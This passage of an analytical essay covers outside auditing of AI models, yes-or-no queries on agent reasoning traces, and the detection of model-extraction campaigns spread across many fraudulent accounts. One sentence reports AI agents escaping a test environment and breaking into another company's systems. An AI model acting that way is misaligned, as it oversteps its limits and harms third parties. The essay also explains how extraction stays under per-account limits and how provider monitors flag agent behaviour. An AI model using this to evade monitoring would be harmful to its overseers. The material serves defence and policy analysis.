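Seeing more layers didn't always help the auditors with types of lies they hadn't trained on. A company that refuses to show its activations could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but this wouldn't help much if the auditor suspected it of faking answers. The first two results come from simple classifiers that the researchers built, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to large models.

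Auditors can't answer every question from outputs alone. Casper and colleagues also want them to see training data, documentation and internal test results, none of which appears in a decision sheet for an output interface.

### Inspection without a copy

Structured access partly resolves this conflict, because an auditor can run tests on a model without possessing it. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that gives auditors a mock version of the model and its data. Auditors write and debug their tests on the mock version, then submit them to run on the real one. The company still has to check what the tests return. Casper and colleagues note that sharing a few weights is probably harmless, but sharing the products of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct the model. An outside body should settle disagreements, since otherwise the company could reject any inconvenient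 test as a security risk.

For tests that need free exploration, auditors can work in a secure research environment at the company's offices. On-site inspections are routine in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Casper and colleagues think auditors with contracts similar to employees' might pose less risk than the employees themselves, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

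*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds safeguards such as accounts that expire automatically and a log of everything the evaluator opens. It also treats time as part of access. Evaluators at Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An auditor with four days of access to every activation may learn less than one with a good API and a month to use it. The decision sheet should therefore state a minimum period as well as an end date.

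Access to a company's offices doesn't guarantee that auditors can investigate freely. In 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI was also allowed to remove non-public information from their report. An audit contract should let auditors choose their own questions and allow the company to remove only details that would help an attacker.

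### What rules and contracts provide

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest is black-box access with little background information, the middle adds some internals such as log-probabilities, and the highest gives full access to the model and its documentation. They believe these levels match the Code's references to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. If they are right, a company could follow the Code while giving evaluators little more than its customers get.

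California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues explain that the definition covers death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so the Hugging Face breach didn't trigger the requirement. Even when developers must report an incident, outside researchers don't gain access to the model.

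When researchers test a public service without an invitation, their requests can look like an attack, and the provider may close their accounts or threaten to sue. The contracts that Casper and colleagues discuss, such as confidentiality agreements, mainly protect the company. A *safe harbour* would protect researchers through a promise not to penalise them in these ways if they act in good faith and follow published rules.

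The imagined company could write this promise into its researcher tier. Researchers would stay within their project plan, delete any personal data they uncovered, and report flaws privately before publishing them. In return, the company would not suspend or sue them for the agreed tests. But this would protect only researchers the panel had accepted. Anyone it had turned down, perhaps for being too critical, would need to be protected by a law or by a promise open to everyone.

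### Debugging an agent without its full trace

Ten traces a month don't answer O’Shei's complaint about hidden reasoning, because they won't help a developer stop a mistake in progress.

Shevlane gives the example of a sniffer dog, which signals whether a bag contains explosives but reveals nothing else about the contents. A program that reads the trace on the provider's side can likewise disclose one fact without the rest. OpenAI already runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If the classifiers find a problem, ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, may ask the user to review the action, while a task running through the API stops.

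These classifiers detect what OpenAI considers unauthorised, but a customer may be concerned about other behaviour. A provider could let the customer submit yes-or-no questions about the trace, such as whether the agent considered changing files outside its folder. With 20 questions per trace, the customer learns at most 20 bits, while a trace of 5,000 tokens can hold about 85,000 bits. Without a limit, the customer could ask about one word at a time and rebuild the trace.

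The customer would still have to trust the provider's program to answer correctly. But the customer can use the monthly allowance of full traces to check some of the answers, including cases where the program found nothing wrong and the agent did damage anyway.

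## Detecting extraction spread over many accounts

The allowances in the previous section apply to each customer, but one competitor can pose as thousands of customers. Each account can then stay within its limit while the competitor collects enough answers to train a model. To detect this, the provider has to find groups of accounts that act together, without mistakenly including honest customers.

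### Why limits per account fail

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 per account, which a programmer who asks Claude for help 30 times a day would reach in about three weeks.

In September, OpenAI described an even more spread-out campaign. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the campaign began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched a pattern for extracting hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports another case from Anthropic, in which Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude within ten days.

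| Campaign | Requests | Accounts or users | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies using Claude | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 in total |
| Reasoning extraction at OpenAI | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 4 in two days |
| Moonshot's relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 in ten days |

These figures all come from the targeted companies, and outsiders can't check them. If they are roughly right, no reasonable limit per account would have stopped the campaigns. With a limit of 100 requests a day, 24,000 accounts could still collect 16 million answers in a week. Blocking the July campaign at OpenAI would have required a limit below four requests per account in two days, which would have made the service useless to everyone else.

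An average across all accounts can hide busier ones. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and said Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, the accounts averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, so a per-account limit might have slowed Moonshot more than the others.

The content of a single request reveals little either. Any business might write the prompt Anthropic gives as an example, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

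The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several ways to collect training material from a model and notes that honest customers have uses for all of them. For example, a competitor can ask a model to grade answers and explain its criteria, then train its own model on the explanations. A company testing its customer service chatbot may send almost the same request. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading. A filter that blocked grading requests would have stopped that part of DeepSeek's campaign, but it would also have blocked a common way of testing software.

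### Signals that connect accounts

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to detect extraction, measured how far each new query was from the caller's earlier ones. For ordinary users of an image classifier, these distances roughly followed a bell curve, while the artificial queries in known attacks produced a different distribution. The method detected all the earlier attacks it was tested on, without a false alarm. But it examined each caller separately, so it would have had almost nothing to measure in a campaign with four requests per user.

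Providers now compare accounts to find links between them. Anthropic says it linked accounts through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing, which suggested that an operator was spreading the work among them. OpenAI's investigation began with the 4,000 users from late July and found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000.

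Changes in behaviour can also help link accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Honest customers also try new models, so such a shift would be weak evidence on its own, but it can support a link that other signals suggest.

A provider needs to combine signals because a large service has so many pairs of accounts, about 500 billion for one million accounts. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the same network and a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending prompts with the same structure. If these coincidences are independent, about 50,000 unrelated pairs will match on both. If the provider also requires a shared payment method, and unrelated accounts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing one, it can expect less than one accidental match.

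The coincidences often aren't independent, though. Colleagues in one office may share a network, a company card and a prompt posted in the team chat. Linking can therefore show that accounts belong together, but the provider needs other evidence of wrongdoing, such as false identities or a large volume of requests that would mainly be useful for training.

Resellers make this kind of extraction harder to detect. According to Anthropic, commercial proxy services sell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts because the company doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The same account can therefore carry requests from a company copying the model and from a developer who only wants help with a website.

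Moonshot's relayed requests would have been particularly hard to recognise from their content. They came from people using Moonshot's product, so they were presumably as varied as ordinary conversations and followed no repeated template. The same answers could serve those customers and later become training data. To detect such traffic, a provider has to rely mainly on account and network signals.

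Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published exact detection rules, which is understandable but departs from the principle of open design. A rule based on wording stops working once attackers learn it and change the wording. Signals that cost money to fake, such as verified identities and separate payment methods, remain more reliable when attackers know about them, so a provider should give them more weight.

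### False alarms among ten million requests

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, and 1 in 10,000 is an extraction attempt. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of the attempts and flags 0.1% of honest requests. It will catch 950 of the 1,000 attempts but also flag 9,999 honest requests, so fewer than one in ten alarms will be correct.

As with guesses about a shared cache, most alarms are false because real cases are rare. Lowering the threshold to catch the remaining 50 attempts would add more false alarms.

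A second classifier can examine just the flagged requests. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real attempts and only 1% of the false alarms:

| | Extraction attempts | Honest requests |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 950 | 9,999 |
| Confirmed by the second | 855 | 100 |

Now about nine in ten alarms are correct, but the service has missed another 95 attempts. The second classifier processes only about 0.1% of the traffic, so the provider can use a much larger model or a human reviewer for this step.

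This works only if the second stage doesn't repeat the first stage's errors. If both use the same text and both tend to flag requests for detailed working, the second might confirm half of the false alarms instead of 1%. About 5,000 honest requests would then still be flagged, and the share of correct alarms would fall to 15%. The second stage should therefore use evidence the first one lacked, such as the account's history or its links to other accounts.

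A provider can also wait for several alarms before acting on an account. If 0.1% of honest requests trigger a false alarm, banning accounts after a single alarm would remove 49% of honest customers who send 670 requests. If alarms were independent, fewer than one in 100 million of these customers would trigger ten. An account that sent 670 extraction attempts would trigger more than 600.

Some customers trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. A tutor who asks for every step of every problem may trigger it ten times in an afternoon. An account that makes only four requests can't reach ten, so to detect a campaign spread over many accounts, the provider has to add up the alarms across linked accounts.

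Adding up alarms over weeks requires the provider to keep records of past requests, which can conflict with a promise to keep no customer data. The provider can reduce the conflict by storing each request's time and classifier score without its text. Even those records reveal something about the customer, so the provider has to mention them in the promise and state when it deletes them.

### Acting against a network

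Banning accounts one at a time has little effect. According to Just Security, new accounts appeared within hours to replace the ones Anthropic banned. Suppose a network has 20,000 accounts, the provider bans 1,000 a day, and the operator replaces each one after three hours. The network loses 3,000 of its 480,000 account-hours per day, or 0.6% of its capacity.

If the provider removes all 20,000 accounts at once, the operator has to rebuild the network without knowing which shared feature exposed it. OKdiario reports that OpenAI acts against the whole network once it has confirmed a violation. Waiting for that confirmation gives the operator more time to collect answers, so a provider may want to limit suspicious accounts' access to the most valuable outputs while it investigates.

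OpenAI also strengthened its controls on new accounts after the July campaign. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. Such programmes tend to serve people with little money or no established company, so stricter checks can exclude some of the people the programmes were meant to help.

In October, Anthropic described three further measures, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The company controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, which addresses the replay flaw described earlier, and uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts. For persistent abusers, it adds bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

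Charging for blocked queries makes repeated guessing more expensive. Suppose a query costs 1.7 cents, as in Zhang and colleagues' distillation experiment, and one extraction attempt in 500 succeeds. An attacker who wants 10,000 traces needs 5 million attempts, which cost about $173 if the provider charges only for the successful ones and about $87,000 if it charges for all of them. A large company can afford that, so charging works best alongside bans and caps. It is also unfair to honest customers whose requests the classifier blocks by mistake, so the provider should refund them.

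Providers can cap usage for a group of linked accounts instead of for each account. A cap of 50,000 requests a week on a suspicious group would hinder an extraction campaign however many accounts it used. If the group turned out to be a university, the cap would do less damage than a ban, and the provider could lift it after a phone call.

Proxy services often sell access to several companies' models, so one provider may recognise accounts that another has missed. Anthropic said industry partners had confirmed some of its findings by observing the same actors on their own platforms. It shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, and published its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) partly to help other developers recognise similar patterns. OpenAI also shares indicators, and Johnson reports that it passed information about the July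 incident to the Frontier Model Forum.

Sharing also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a small company's network address, several others may block the company without examining the evidence. Each shared indicator should therefore include an expiry date and how certain the provider was, and recipients should investigate before they ban anyone.

Distillers pay for their queries like other customers, so enforcement costs the provider money, and a provider might be tempted to ignore distillation. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. Not all of that traffic was distillation, because the same networks carry other people's requests.

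### What the reported results measure

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic claimed that its new measures had cut the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%. The range comes from a count of reasoning tokens, which Anthropic described as "10 to 100 times lower" than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic also claimed a false positive rate below 0.1% and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

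The difference between cutting extraction by 90% and by 99% could decide whether a campaign is worth running. Suppose distillers had been getting 100,000 reasoning traces a month. A 90% cut would leave them with 10,000 a month, about as many as Zhang and colleagues used to train a student model. After a 99% cut, they would need ten months to collect that many.

However, Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If a campaign now evades detection, its traces are missing from the new total, and the measures look more successful than they are. The claim also covers only reasoning tokens. Competitors can still train on ordinary answers, which taught student models a good deal in some of the experiments described earlier.

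The false positive rate is just as hard to interpret. If it is the final rate for individual requests, 0.1% allows up to 10,000 false alarms in every 10 million honest requests. A lower rate would matter more to customers than slightly better detection. If Anthropic published the number of successful appeals, outsiders could better judge how often it restricts the wrong people, although some of those people will never appeal.

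OpenAI instead reports the number of accounts it acts against in distillation campaigns, which has ranged from thousands to tens of thousands a week in 2026 and rose considerably over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable. More bans could mean more attacks, better detection or faster replacement of banned accounts. An operator who runs 1,000 accounts at a time and replaces them all each day after they are banned adds 7,000 to the weekly total without running a larger campaign.

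A provider can estimate how many fraudulent accounts it misses by comparing the results of two independent detection methods. Suppose one method relies on payments and finds 800 fraudulent accounts, and another relies on prompts and finds 600. The lists share 480 accounts, so the second method found 60% of those on the first. If it finds the same share of all fraudulent accounts, there are about 1,000 in total. The two lists together contain 920, so both methods missed about 80.

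This estimate will be too low if some accounts are good at avoiding both methods. The provider can test for that by asking a separate team to run practice extraction campaigns without telling the investigators. If the investigators find 18 of 20, the provider can use the two they missed to improve the methods. An outside auditor could run the same exercise, which would make the provider's figures more credible than a count of its own bans.

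### Who was behind the campaigns

Connecting 15,000 users to one another doesn't reveal who employs them. OpenAI said it was unclear whether a single actor was behind all the activity it saw in July, but it attributed a core cluster to individuals associated with Moonshot. It did not publish technical evidence for that attribution, and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how many of the extraction attempts had succeeded.

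Moonshot denied in July that it had distilled Kimi K3, but that was before OpenAI's September report, so the denial doesn't answer the report's specific accusation. The denial also covers only how Moonshot made one model, and people associated with a company could extract reasoning that the company didn't use in that model. According to Tom's Hardware, even OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought in July that it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models.

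Anthropic has described its evidence in more detail. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, and said the metadata of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions. These details make its case stronger than an accusation alone, but Anthropic hasn't released the underlying records. Releasing them could expose customers' data and its detection methods.

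The US government has supported the companies' account. On 8 September, the NSA, the country's signals intelligence agency, released joint advisory AA26-251A with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) (NSA, 2026). According to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

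The agencies allege that these companies obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They date the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier and think the Chinese government was probably aware of them. That is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them, which matters to anyone deciding whether to treat the campaigns as the work of companies or of a state.

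The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also covers which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. A provider can compare these details with its own records. The case against the companies would be stronger if several providers independently found the same disguises than if they all relied on one provider's list of suspicious accounts.

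### Whether the campaigns amount to theft

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to what they call "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale". Johnson points out that the American companies they defend are themselves being sued by artists, authors and media organisations over the use of copyrighted work in training. AI companies and open-source organisations also commonly distil other systems for legitimate work or research.

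The lawsuits weaken the argument that learning from someone else's text without permission is theft, though they don't make fraudulent accounts acceptable. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a trade secret claim based on distillation as the companies describe it is very unlikely to succeed under current US law. Distillation often breaks the terms of service, but the institute argues that "theft" would have no clear limit if it covered every such breach.

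Using false identities or bypassing access limits is legally more serious. According to the institute, such conduct could support a civil or criminal claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against computer misuse. A provider preparing for a dispute should therefore keep evidence of how the accounts were opened, which may matter more in court than proof that the prompts were good training material.

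It is also unclear how much the campaigns helped the Chinese companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic says the companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. It uses this claim to defend US limits on chip exports, which it has long supported, so it has both a political and a commercial interest in the answer.

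The reported volumes don't show how much the extraction helped. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total. That is still ten times the largest number of queries in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so it could improve a particular skill. But in those experiments, even real reasoning traces closed only about a quarter of the gap between the small student model and its teacher on one test. A company also needs a good base model and the computing power to train it.

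Anthropic could provide better evidence than anyone else if it still has the conversations. It could train one copy of an open model on the 13 million exchanges it attributes to MiniMax, and another on the same number of answers from a free model. The difference in improvement between the two copies would show how much Claude's answers could have added, though it wouldn't prove that MiniMax achieved the same gain.

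### Conversations collected elsewhere

Account controls also can't protect conversations that have already left the service. A competitor could offer to buy saved chats from customers, or pay the maker of a popular application for its records. The provider would find no shared payments or synchronised requests, because the chats would come from thousands of unrelated people asking their own questions. The sale could also take place months after the last response.

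A provider can forbid such sales in its terms, but it can enforce the ban only when it discovers a sale. Limiting what each response contains takes effect before any sale. If an application never received full reasoning traces in readable form, its owner can't sell them, although the answers and summaries it did receive may still be worth buying.
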